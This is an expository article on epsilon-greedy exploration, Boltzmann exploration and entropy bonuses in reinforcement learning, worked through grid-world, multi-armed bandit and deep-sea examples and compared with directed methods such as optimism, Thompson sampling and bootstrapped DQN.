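# How well epsilon-greedy exploration and entropy bonuses work in deep reinforcement learning

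## What are epsilon-greedy exploration and entropy bonuses?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. The agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, because some may be better than the ones it knows. Most agents explore in one of two simple ways. Epsilon-greedy exploration (usually written ε-greedy) makes the agent occasionally take a random action. An entropy bonus adds a term to the agent's objective that grows with the randomness of its choices.

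### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot starts in the top left corner of a grid. A coin worth 1 lies three cells to its right, and a coin worth 10 lies three cells below it. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. After three moves, the robot and the coins return to their starting positions.

The state s is the cell where the robot stands (strictly, it also includes the number of moves left). The action a is the robot's move, and the reward r is the worth of any coin it picks up. An episode is one run from the corner to the reset, and the horizon H is the number of steps in an episode, here three. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

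The value function Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Under the best policy, moving right from the corner has a value of 1, since only the small coin is then within reach. Moving down has a value of 10, and moving up or left has a value of 0 because the agent then has too few moves left to reach either coin. In tasks with long or endless episodes, agents usually multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay.

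The agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, nudges the estimate of Q(s, a) after each step towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where s′ is the next state. The action with the highest estimate is the greedy action, and the greedy policy always takes it.

Suppose all the robot's estimates start at zero, and it moves at random and happens to reach the small coin first. After a few more visits, its estimate for moving right from the corner has climbed towards 1, while its estimate for moving down is still 0. A greedy robot will go right in every episode from then on. It never corrects its estimates, because the evidence against them is in cells it never enters.

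Two common measures of this failure are regret and sample complexity. Regret is the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with always following the best policy. The greedy robot loses 9 per episode, so after 100 episodes its regret has grown by 900. Sample complexity is the number of episodes or steps the agent needs to find a near-optimal policy, and this robot never finds one, however long it trains. Exploration fixes the problem, but each time the robot tries something else, it may miss a coin it already knows how to get.

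### Epsilon-greedy and other forms of dithering

The ε-greedy rule is: with probability ε take a uniformly random action, and otherwise take the greedy action. If there are A actions, this gives

$$\pi(a|s) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/A & \text{for the greedy action,}\\ \varepsilon/A & \text{for every other action.}\end{cases}$$

The greedy action gets the extra ε/A because the random draw can pick it too. With ε = 0.1, the robot in the corner goes right 92.5% of the time and tries each of the other three moves 2.5% of the time.

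Most agents start with a large ε, because their early estimates are worthless, and lower it as they learn. The classic example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lowered its ε linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there for the other nine million. A later Atari setup, in *$q$-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022), lowers ε further, from 1 to 0.01 over the first tenth of training, after which the agent picks only one action in a hundred at random.

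Q-learning works well with this noise because its update uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next. The agent can therefore learn about the greedy policy while following a more random one.

Boltzmann exploration (also known as softmax exploration) takes the size of the estimates into account:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}.$$

The temperature τ controls the randomness. With the robot's mistaken estimates of 1 for right and 0 for the other moves, τ = 1 makes it go right 47.5% of the time and try each other move 17.5% of the time. At τ = 0.1 it goes right about 99.99% of the time, so it is effectively greedy.

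When actions are continuous, such as the torque of a motor, agents usually explore with Gaussian noise. The agent computes its preferred action and adds a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so large changes are rarer than small ones.

All three rules are forms of dithering, which means exploring by randomly changing the preferred action, without regard to what is still unknown. The main waste, according to Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, is that a dithering agent keeps trying actions it already knows to be bad. Even after the robot has bumped into the left wall a thousand times, it will still try left as often as it tries down.

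### The entropy of a policy, and two ways to use it

Many agents learn a policy directly. A neural network outputs the action probabilities, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Such an agent needs no separate exploration rule as long as its policy stays random. The danger is that an early lucky action drives its own probability up to nearly 1, after which the agent hardly tries anything else. Hence the idea of rewarding randomness, for which one first needs a measure of it. The standard measure is entropy:

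$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s).$$

With four actions and natural logarithms, a uniform policy has the maximum entropy, log 4, or about 1.39. A policy that gives 97% to one action and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of about 0.17, and a deterministic policy has an entropy of 0. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum, and the entropy can be negative. A one-dimensional Gaussian policy, for example, has negative entropy when its standard deviation σ is below about 0.24.

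An entropy bonus multiplies the policy's entropy by a weight τ (many papers write α or β) and adds it to what the agent maximises. The placement of this term matters a great deal. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) named the two versions entropy cost and entropy reward.

An entropy cost enters only when the agent updates its policy. An influential example is A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and share what they learn. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the policy's parameters θ in the direction

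$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\,\bigl(R - V(s)\bigr) + \tau\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)).$$

Here R is the total reward that followed the action, and V(s) is the agent's estimate of the average total reward from state s. The first term makes better-than-average actions more likely, and the second pulls all the action probabilities towards uniform.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses entropy in the same way. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines an objective that combines a term for improving the policy, a penalty for errors in the value estimate, and the entropy bonus. The improvement term contains a clipping threshold that limits the incentive to move the policy far in one update. This threshold is also written ε, and is typically 0.2, but it is unrelated to the ε in epsilon-greedy exploration.

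An entropy reward goes into the reward itself, at every step. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \bigl[\, r_t + \tau\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t)) \,\bigr],$$

an approach that goes by the name of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. As τ goes to 0, the ordinary objective comes back. For any larger τ the value estimates change too, because they now include the entropy that the agent expects to collect later. The value of a state becomes

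$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[\,Q(s,a) - \tau \log \pi(a|s)\,\bigr].$$

With an entropy reward and τ = 0.2, a robot that picks every move uniformly at random collects about 0.28 in entropy per move, or 0.83 over the episode, so wandering at random earns nearly as much as the small coin. With an entropy cost, the robot's value estimates still count only coins. The bonus makes its choice of move in the current cell more random, but it does not make the robot favor cells where it would act randomly.

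The best-known algorithm with an entropy reward is soft actor-critic, from the paper *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). Its critic network estimates Q with future entropy included, and its actor network is the policy. Each update moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ). This is the Boltzmann formula again, so τ can stand for both the temperature and the entropy weight.

Choosing τ by hand is awkward. If someone doubles the worth of every coin, the best policy in the ordinary sense stays the same, but the balance between coins and entropy shifts just as if τ had been halved. In a follow-up paper, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, made the adjustment automatic. The user sets a target entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$, and the algorithm changes τ by gradient steps that reduce

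$$J(\tau) = \tau\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))] - \bar{\mathcal{H}}\bigr).$$

So τ falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. The target applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic in states where one action is clearly best and more random in states where no action stands out.

### Where the methods came from, and what people claim for entropy

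Watkins introduced Q-learning in his Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). He may also have been the first to use ε-greedy, though it is so simple that somebody had probably tried it before. DQN made Q-learning with ε-greedy a default in deep reinforcement learning.

The entropy bonus comes from two sources, neither of which had much to do with agents exploring an unknown environment. In *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Williams and Peng (1991) searched for the optima of fixed mathematical functions. One of their variants of REINFORCE, the ancestor of today's policy-learning methods, included a strategy of maximising entropy, and it did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure. A3C's entropy term comes from this work. The second source is Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle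 of Maximum Causal Entropy*, which is about predicting human behaviour from a small number of examples. Soft actor-critic builds on that line of work.

The most common claim about entropy bonuses is that they improve exploration. Mnih and colleagues reported that the bonus in A3C did so by making the policy less likely to settle too early on a poor, near-certain choice. Schulman and colleagues said PPO's bonus was there "to ensure sufficient exploration", although they left it out when they compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) repeats their explanation in the same words, and the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says slightly more cautiously that the bonus "can encourage exploration".

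Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) argued in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* that, in some environments, a more random policy makes the objective smoother, so gradient ascent gets stuck less often and can take larger steps. Entropy could help in this way even if it didn't help the agent discover new states.

Then there is robustness. A policy that had to succeed during training while acting partly at random ought to cope better with surprises later. Haarnoja and colleagues credit Ziebart with the argument and illustrate it with a four-legged robot. It learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours, and then managed a slope, a barrier of wooden blocks and a set of steps without further training. They put this down to entropy, but they sent no robot over the same course that had learned without it, so the demonstration alone cannot settle the matter. (When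 Yu and colleagues later took the entropy reward out of soft actor-critic and kept only the cost, performance and robustness were comparable or better.)

### Directed exploration

Directed exploration, the alternative to these methods, guides the agent using an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from a lack of data and that more observations would remove. One approach is optimism. The robot assumes that an unvisited cell holds the best thing its data still allow, goes there, and drops the assumption if it finds nothing. Another is Thompson sampling, in which the agent randomly draws one value function from those its data leave plausible and acts greedily on it. This randomness shrinks as the data accumulate. A third approach is the novelty bonus, an extra reward for visiting states that are rare or poorly predicted. It is easy to confuse with an entropy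 bonus, but it depends on where the agent has been, whereas an entropy bonus depends only on how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities.

Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for directed exploration that plans over several steps to reach a place where the agent can learn something. On some problems, dithering needs exponentially more episodes than deep exploration. People still use dithering mostly because it is easy, since an ε-greedy agent needs only a random number generator to explore. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, point out that the known methods with worst-case guarantees for general function classes, such as neural networks, have to solve intricate optimisation problems or sample from intricate distributions.

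These two papers use the word "myopic" differently. For Osband and colleagues, a myopic agent seeks only the information that its next action will bring. It explores more intelligently than a dithering agent but does not plan ahead. Dann and colleagues apply the word to dithering itself, and ε-greedy is their standard example of myopic exploration.

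## What does random exploration cost when each choice stands alone?

The easiest test of an exploration rule is the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after casino slot machines. At each step, an agent pulls one of several machines, called arms, and sees what it pays. Each arm's average payout stays the same, and no pull changes what later pulls can earn. There is one state and the horizon H is 1, so unlike the robot in the grid, the agent can try any arm at any step. It only has to find the best arm without wasting too many pulls on the others.

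### A constant ε

Suppose there are ten arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and the other nine pay 1 with probability 0.5. The agent uses ε-greedy with ε = 0.1. Assume, generously, that it already knows which arm is best. It still acts at random on a tenth of its steps, nine-tenths of those random pulls land on a worse arm, and each of these costs 0.1 on average. The regret per step is therefore

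$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009,$$

or 9,000 over a million steps and 90,000 over ten million. It grows linearly for ever, because the agent explores as much at the end as at the beginning.

Some regret is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins worked out how much in 1985, in a result that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) restate in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. Any strategy that does well on all problems of this kind has to pull each worse arm about (ln T)/D times in T steps, where D measures how easy it is to tell that arm's payouts from the best arm's (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two). Here

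$$D = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.0204.$$

When T is a million, ln T is about 13.8, so the bound works out to about 677 pulls for each of the nine worse arms. At a regret of 0.1 per pull, the total is 9 × 677 × 0.1, or about 610. The bound is asymptotic, meaning it limits how slowly regret can grow in the long run, and 610 is only its leading term, so a good algorithm's regret could be above or below 610 at a million steps. The leading term still grows far more slowly than ε-greedy's regret. At ten million steps it is about 710, compared with 90,000 for ε-greedy.

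A smaller ε lowers the slope, but the agent also corrects its mistakes more slowly. With ε = 0.01, a best arm that has had a run of bad luck gets a random pull only once in 1,000 steps, and it takes a few hundred pulls to tell 0.6 from 0.5 with any confidence. With ε = 0, the agent can get stuck, as the greedy robot did. If it pulls each arm once and is greedy from then on, there is a 40% chance that the best arm gives no reward on its first pull. Some other arm will almost certainly have given a reward, so that arm's average stays above zero and the agent never goes back to the best one. It then loses 0.1 per step, or 100,000 over a million steps. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the same explanation for why greedy agents generally have linear regret.

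A constant ε offers limited help in a changing world, though people sometimes defend it because an agent that keeps exploring will notice changes. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that even when the best arm changes only once, the worst-case regret of ε-greedy is at least T/8 for any value of ε. After a long stable period, the agent's average reward estimates change slowly, so it keeps favouring the arm that used to be best. A larger ε shortens this delay but wastes more pulls on random arms.

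### Lowering ε over time

The obvious fix is to explore less as the estimates improve. Auer and colleagues proved that regret grows only logarithmically if ε falls as 1/t:

$$\varepsilon_t = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{cA}{d^2\,t}\right\}.$$

Here A is the number of arms, c is a constant (about 5 or more for the proof to hold), and d is a lower bound on the gap, the difference in average payout between the best and second-best arms. The logarithm appears because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T is roughly ln T.

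In the ten-arm example, the gap is 0.1. With c = 5 and d = 0.1, the agent acts entirely at random for 5,000 steps, and then acts at random with probability 5,000/t at step t. The random pulls lose about 2,800 in total reward over a million steps and 3,900 over ten million, far less than with a constant ε.

The difficulty is choosing d without knowing the gap. A cautious choice of d = 0.01 makes the agent act at random for the first 500,000 steps, and it loses about 76,000 in total reward over a million steps, much more than with ε fixed at 0.1. If d is too high, ε may drop before the agent can tell the arms apart, and the agent can get stuck on a bad one.

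Auer and colleagues saw this sensitivity in their experiments on seven bandits, with 100,000 steps each. Even though they gave the schedule the true gap, they found no value of c that worked reasonably well on all seven. When they tuned c separately for each problem, ε-greedy almost always performed best, but its performance usually fell rapidly as c moved away from the best value. One of the two clear exceptions closely resembles the example above. It has one arm paying 0.55 on average and nine paying 0.45, and uniform exploration loses a lot of reward when most of the arms are bad.

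What can ε-greedy guarantee if nobody knows the gap? Suppose ε falls as t^(−a), and ignore constants and logarithms. Over T steps the agent makes about T^(1−a) random pulls, and as *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) shows, these alone cost regret of that order. They also limit what the agent knows. An average over n pulls is typically off by about 1/√n, so the agent can still confuse two arms whose gap is about T^(−(1−a)/2). In the worst case the gap is just that size, and the greedy steps lose

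$$T \times T^{-(1-a)/2} = T^{(1+a)/2}.$$

Faster decay reduces the first loss and increases the second. They balance at a = 1/3, where both are T^(2/3). The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for ε of order t^(−1/3), and Dann and colleagues' more general guarantee for ε-greedy gives the same rate. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), T^(2/3) is also the best achievable rate when the amount of exploration does not depend on the rewards the agent has seen.

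Methods that do respond to the rewards can bring this down to about √T. At a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. The standard example is UCB1, an optimistic rule that adds a margin of √(2 ln t / n) to the average of an arm with n pulls and picks the arm with the highest total. It passes over a bad arm once the margin is too small to make up for the arm's low average. UCB1 doesn't need the gap as an input, because it keeps trying a bad arm for longer when the gap is smaller.

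These guarantees are about growth, though, and they can be loose at any particular T. For the ten-arm example, the bound that Auer and colleagues prove for UCB1 comes to about 9,950 at a million steps, so it does not even establish that UCB1 beats ε = 0.1 by then. (At ten million it does, with 11,600 against 90,000.)

Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* that exploring enough to rule out settling permanently on a bad arm sacrifices reward, so over a fixed number of steps it may be better to accept a small chance of that mistake. Their agent is greedy, but it scores an arm with S successes in N pulls as (S + α)/(N + β), as if the arm had already had α successes in β pulls. As α and β grow, the chance of settling on a bad arm falls exponentially, but the agent loses more reward by giving every arm a longer trial. In their simulations, the calibrated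 version consistently matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading methods. The method is more optimistic than ordinary greed, because they require α/β to be at least the best arm's true average, which makes an arm with few pulls look better than its record.

### One temperature for every arm

*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) showed that Boltzmann exploration is no more effective than ε-greedy on bandits, even though it takes arms with lower estimated values less often. The paper studied the usual version, in which an arm's estimated value is its average reward so far and the temperature τ only falls.

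If the temperature τ falls too slowly, the agent keeps pulling bad arms even when it knows every arm's average reward exactly. With two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, τ has to fall about as fast as Δ/ln(tΔ²) to keep regret logarithmic. But if τ is below 1/(2 ln t) from the start, regret can be linear. In one example, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and a better arm gives 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. With some fixed probability, the better arm gives 0 on each of its first few pulls. Its observed average is then 0, and the probability of pulling it again shrinks so fast that the sum over all future steps is finite, so there is a real chance that the agent never pulls it again.

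When the gap Δ is small, the two conditions conflict. With Δ = 0.1 and t = 1,000,000, the first formula gives a temperature of about 0.011 and the second about 0.036. A schedule cool enough to stop wasting pulls is therefore also cool enough to lock in an early mistake, if it has followed the same formula from the start.

One remedy is to hold τ at 1 for a while and then lower it sharply. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that this gives logarithmic regret, but it requires knowing both the gap and the total number of steps, and their formula can hold τ at 1 for much longer than needed. In the ten-arm example, the agent would explore almost uniformly for about 600,000 of the million steps, adding more than 50,000 to its regret.

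Their better remedy starts from another way to carry out Boltzmann exploration, which is to add independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, scaled by τ, to every arm's average and pick the arm with the highest result. This gives exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. The flaw is that an arm with three pulls gets the same amount of noise as an arm with 3,000, although its average is much less certain. They scaled the noise by C/√n instead, where n is the arm's own number of pulls and C is a constant. This makes the exploration directed rather than dithering, because an unlucky arm with few pulls gets large noise and soon has another chance, while a well-tested bad arm gets little. Regret is then of order (A log² T)/Δ, or √(AT) log A regardless of the gap, and the agent doesn't need to know Δ or T.

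The experiment used ten arms and ran for a million steps, with a gap of only 0.01. Some ordinary Boltzmann schedules did reasonably well when their parameters happened to suit the problem. When the best arm's first 5,000 rewards were set to zero, every ordinary schedule failed to identify it, while UCB and the repaired method still performed well. A losing streak that long would practically never happen by chance, so this is a stress test, but the proof needs only a short streak.

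*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that a policy with Boltzmann-shaped probabilities finds the best arm if gradient steps adjust it gradually. Boltzmann exploration therefore fails because it treats raw averages as equally reliable, not because of the shape of its distribution. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, prove that a single falling temperature is nearly optimal when there are about √T arms and enough of them are close to perfect. In that case, an agent that gives up on one good arm by mistake will find plenty of others, and most of its random pulls will land on good arms.

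### When the situations vary

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some features before it acts, and the best action depends on them. A news site, for example, may know a reader's location before it picks a headline. The largest comparison suggests that exploration matters less here, even though there is more to learn.

*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) converted 533 existing datasets, nearly all of them for classification, into contextual bandits. The features of each example became the context and the possible labels became the actions. The agent learned only whether its chosen label was right. Its score was its average loss over the whole run, so exploration worsened the score unless it improved later choices enough to make up for the early mistakes. All the agents used linear models. The paper used a vote over 200 datasets to choose most settings and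 compared the methods on 324 others, where the learning rate was still tuned for each dataset.

The table counts the datasets on which each method did significantly better or worse than greedy and ε-greedy.

| Method | How it explores | Wins–losses against greedy | Wins–losses against ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | Optimism | 16–8 | 71–4 |
| Greedy | Not deliberately | – | 59–6 |
| Cover-NU | Picks among deliberately varied policies | 33–41 | 75–19 |
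| Greedy bagging | Approximate Thompson sampling | 16–65 | 49–31 |
| ε-greedy | Random action with ε = 0.02 | 6–59 | – |

An optimistic method performed best, but an agent with no deliberate exploration came a close second, and ε-greedy came last of the five. The vote had selected ε = 0.02, the smallest of the three candidate values. A variant that chose randomly only among actions that might still be the best beat ordinary ε-greedy on 37 datasets and lost to it on 2, which suggests that much of ε-greedy's disadvantage came from trying actions already known to be bad.

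Greedy does well here because differences between contexts can lead it to try different actions. In a plain bandit, a greedy agent that underrates an arm can keep passing it over, since it makes the same comparison at every step. But a news site that underrates its sports story may still show it to readers in a city whose team has just won. Their clicks then improve the site's estimate for other readers too. Earlier work cited by Bietti and colleagues proves that greedy agents can have low regret when the contexts are diverse enough. If an action looks worse than some alternative in every context, however, a greedy agent won't try it and can do arbitrarily badly.

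The scores support only limited conclusions. Of the 525 datasets with a single correct label, 404 have only two actions, so there is little to explore. The ranking also depends on tuning. When every method used its best settings for each dataset and losses were coded as 0 and 1, greedy's lead over ε-greedy shrank to a net 5 datasets out of 530, although ε-greedy had more settings to choose from. The data were also stationary, which favours agents that stop exploring. Random actions also have a benefit that the scores don't measure, because the logs from ε-greedy were much better for estimating afterwards how a quite different policy would have done.

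Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give the theoretical counterpart in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, which identifies the exact condition under which greedy has sublinear regret in bandits with a known reward structure, including contextual ones. When this condition holds, almost any reasonable algorithm also succeeds, so greedy's success is a sign that the problem was easy to explore. Exploration is much easier in a contextual bandit because the next context doesn't depend on what the agent does, whereas the robot in the grid sees only the cells it walks to.

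## Why can epsilon-greedy need exponentially many episodes?

On a bandit, an ε-greedy agent wastes many pulls but eventually tries every arm. It has no similar guarantee of reaching every state when its actions determine which states it sees next. If the only informative state is 20 steps away, the agent has to take 20 correct steps in a single episode before it learns anything useful. If it chooses steps at random, the probability of doing this shrinks exponentially with the distance.

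### The deep-sea problem

Osband and colleagues show this with a problem they call deep-sea exploration. A boat starts in the top left cell of an N × N grid. At every step it moves down one row and either one column right or one column left (at the left edge, a left move takes it straight down), so an episode lasts N steps. The bottom right cell holds a chest, which the agent opens by choosing right there. The chest is equally likely to contain treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and its contents are the same in every episode.

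The boat can reach the chest only along the diagonal, by going right every time. After one left move, it can no longer get far enough right. Each right move along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each left move gives 0. If the chest holds treasure, the best policy is to go right N times, for a total reward of 0.99. If it holds a bomb, the best policy is to go left, for a total of 0.

The agent knows all of this except what is in the chest and which of its two buttons moves it right in each cell. The buttons' effects differ between cells but never change, so pressing either button once in a cell shows what both do there.

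An agent that presses buttons uniformly at random goes right with probability 1/2 at each step. Its chance of opening the chest in an episode is (1/2)^N, so it needs 2^N episodes on average. That is about a million episodes for N = 20 and about 1.1 quadrillion for N = 50 (the paper's figure of "over a quintillion" is a mistake).

An ε-greedy agent does worse, because all it can learn about right moves before it opens the chest is that they cost something. Suppose its value estimates start at 0. The first time it goes right from a diagonal cell, its estimate for that move drops slightly below 0, and left becomes the greedy action there. From then on, it goes right from that cell with a probability of only ε/2. Once this is true of every cell on the diagonal, the chance of opening the chest is

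$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^N.$$

For N = 20 and ε = 0.1, this probability is 0.05^20, or about 10^−26, compared with about 10^−6 when choosing actions uniformly at random. At a billion episodes per second, the epsilon-greedy agent would take about three billion years on average to succeed once.

That figure assumes the agent has learned to go left all the way down. If it has learned this only in the first ten cells and picks at random in the other ten, its chance of reaching the treasure is about 10^−16. No value of ε gives a chance above (1/2)^N, since the agent never prefers right until it has seen the treasure. The penalty for moving right affects Boltzmann exploration less because it is small. At a temperature of 0.01, Boltzmann exploration's chance is about 60% of the purely random agent's, so it also needs more than 2^N episodes.

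The same problem can arise without a grid or a penalty, as in a combination lock with 20 dials and four settings on each, where any wrong setting ends the attempt. A random agent opens the lock with probability 4^−20 per attempt, or about one in a trillion. An agent that remembers which settings failed makes at most 60 mistakes, three per dial.

### Agents that need about N episodes

An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it sees otherwise. In every diagonal cell where it knows the buttons, it goes right. When it comes to a diagonal cell it has not visited before, it has to guess. A right guess takes it further down the diagonal, and a wrong one ruins the episode but teaches it the correct button for next time. There are N − 1 diagonal cells above the chest, so it makes at most N − 1 wrong guesses on the way and arrives within N episodes. On average it takes (N +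 1)/2, or 10.5 for N = 20. (It may need one more episode if it presses the wrong button at the chest itself.)

A Thompson-style agent samples a guess about what the chest contains at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. It behaves like the optimistic agent if the guess is treasure and goes left if the guess is a bomb. About half its episodes are useful for finding the chest, so its expected time to reach it is within about 2N episodes.

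A purely greedy agent values the unopened chest at its average, 0, so it has no reason to accept the penalty for reaching it. It can get there only in the first episode, when it doesn't know what the buttons do and might go right N times by luck. After that, it knows how to go left from the starting cell and always does so.

An agent that looks for information one step ahead fails in the same way. After the first episode, neither button in the starting cell has anything left to reveal, and going right costs something, so the agent goes left for ever. Both agents will probably never open the chest, which makes their expected learning time infinite. (Osband and colleagues' table agrees, although a sentence next to it gives 2^N.)

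| Agent | Expected episodes | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | At most about N | 20 | 50 |
| Thompson-style | At most about 2N | 40 | 100 |
| Uniformly random | 2^N | 10^6 | 10^15 |
| ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, after learning to go left | 20^N | 10^26 | 10^65 |
| Greedy, or seeking information one step ahead | Infinite | – | – |

### Three faults of dithering

Dithering fails here for three separate reasons, and the numbers above show how much each one matters.

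Dithering does not rule out bad actions, which also hurts it on bandits. With ε = 0.1, the agent starts 95% of its episodes by going left, long after it has learned that there is nothing of value there. Fixing this alone would not help much, because the agent that looks one step ahead never repeats an action just to see what it does, and it still doesn't find the chest.

Greedy steps also undo random ones. If an ε-greedy agent happens to go right, it has a 95% chance of going left on its next move, which puts the chest out of reach. This explains the whole difference between the random agent's 10^−6 and the ε-greedy agent's 10^−26, since the ratio between them is ε^N, or 10^−20. In problems where the agent can turn back, greedy steps keep it close to its usual path.

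The remaining factor of (1/2)^N affects even an agent that takes no greedy steps. Such an agent chooses each action independently, so it can't commit to a plan such as going right all the way to the bottom. The Thompson-style agent is random too, but it draws one guess about the chest per episode and acts on it throughout. If it drew a new guess at every step, it would go right only half the time, even in cells it knew, and its chance of going right all the way would fall back to (1/2)^N.

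Temporally extended ε-greedy repeats each random action for several steps, which makes exploration somewhat more persistent. This wouldn't help in deep sea, because the same action moves the agent left in some cells and right in others.

Random actions also hurt the agent after it has found the treasure. If it has learned the whole route but keeps ε at 0.1, it completes the route in 36% of episodes for N = 20 and 8% for N = 50.

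### Where the result comes from

The contrast between polynomial and exponential learning times predates the deep sea benchmark. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) presented algorithms that come close to the best possible return after a number of actions polynomial in the horizon and the numbers of states and actions. Osband and colleagues credit them with recognising that learning this fast requires deep exploration. Brafman and Tennenholtz obtained the same guarantee with an agent that maximises observed rewards plus uncertainty, according to *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of results in the field.

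Kakade's 2003 thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, examines how much data an agent must collect to learn successfully. Osband and colleagues cite it for the result that ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration can take time exponential in the number of states or the horizon.

The early polynomial-time algorithms kept a separate record for every state. That is impossible when states are screen images, so for years the agents used on large problems had no efficient way to explore.

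### Deep exploration with neural networks

Randomised value functions are an attempt to bring Thompson sampling to large problems. Before each episode, the agent adds random noise to its recorded rewards, fits a value function to the noisy records, and acts greedily on that function until the episode ends. The noise averages out where the agent has plenty of data, but where data is scarce it can make an action look much better than it is. The value estimates of earlier states then rise too, because they depend on the states that follow, so the agent heads towards a distant, unfamiliar state from the start of the episode.

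The noise has to stay fixed while the agent works backwards from late states to early ones. If the agent drew fresh noise at every stage, high and low errors would partly cancel before they reached the starting state.

For problems small enough to record in a table, Osband and colleagues proved that this method's regret over L episodes is at most of order H²√(XAL), ignoring logarithmic factors, where X is the number of states at each step and A the number of actions. This bound applies to the average regret over problems drawn from a particular prior distribution. In *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, Ishfaq, Cui and colleagues (2021) proved a worst-case bound for a variant that fits several noisy value functions and uses the highest estimate. Their bound covers function classes well beyond tables that meet several conditions, including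 a limit on how many observations can each be surprising given the earlier ones.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early version for neural networks. It gives one network several output layers, called heads, each with its own estimate of Q. The agent picks a head at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. It is enough for one head to overrate an untried action at the edge of the explored region, even if no head begins with the correct policy, because training then passes the high value back towards the start. The heads' random initial weights kept them different enough for this to work even when they all trained on the same data.

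"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" tested several exploration methods on chains of N states, with a small reward near the start and a larger one at the far end. Agents had 2,000 episodes to learn each chain. The paper's lower bound implies that an agent without deep exploration needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which exceeds 2,000 for any chain longer than 21 states. Only bootstrapped DQN did well on long chains. One of the methods that failed was identical except that it picked a new head (one of the network's several value estimates) at every step instead of every episode. It estimated uncertainty in the same way, so it failed because it didn't follow one head for a whole episode. Each result is the median of only three runs, but the gap between the methods is what the lower bound predicts.

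In their work on randomised value functions, Osband and colleagues later tested exploration on a task less like a maze, in which the agent had to swing up and balance a pole hanging from a cart. Each push reduced the reward by 0.01, and each moment with the pole upright and steady added 1. DQN with ε-greedy exploration learned to stay still, however slowly ε fell from 1 to 0. An agent that used an ensemble of 20 networks of the same design, following one per episode, learned to swing the pole up. It failed when the value functions were linear or had only a single layer, so success depended on the network as well as on exploration.

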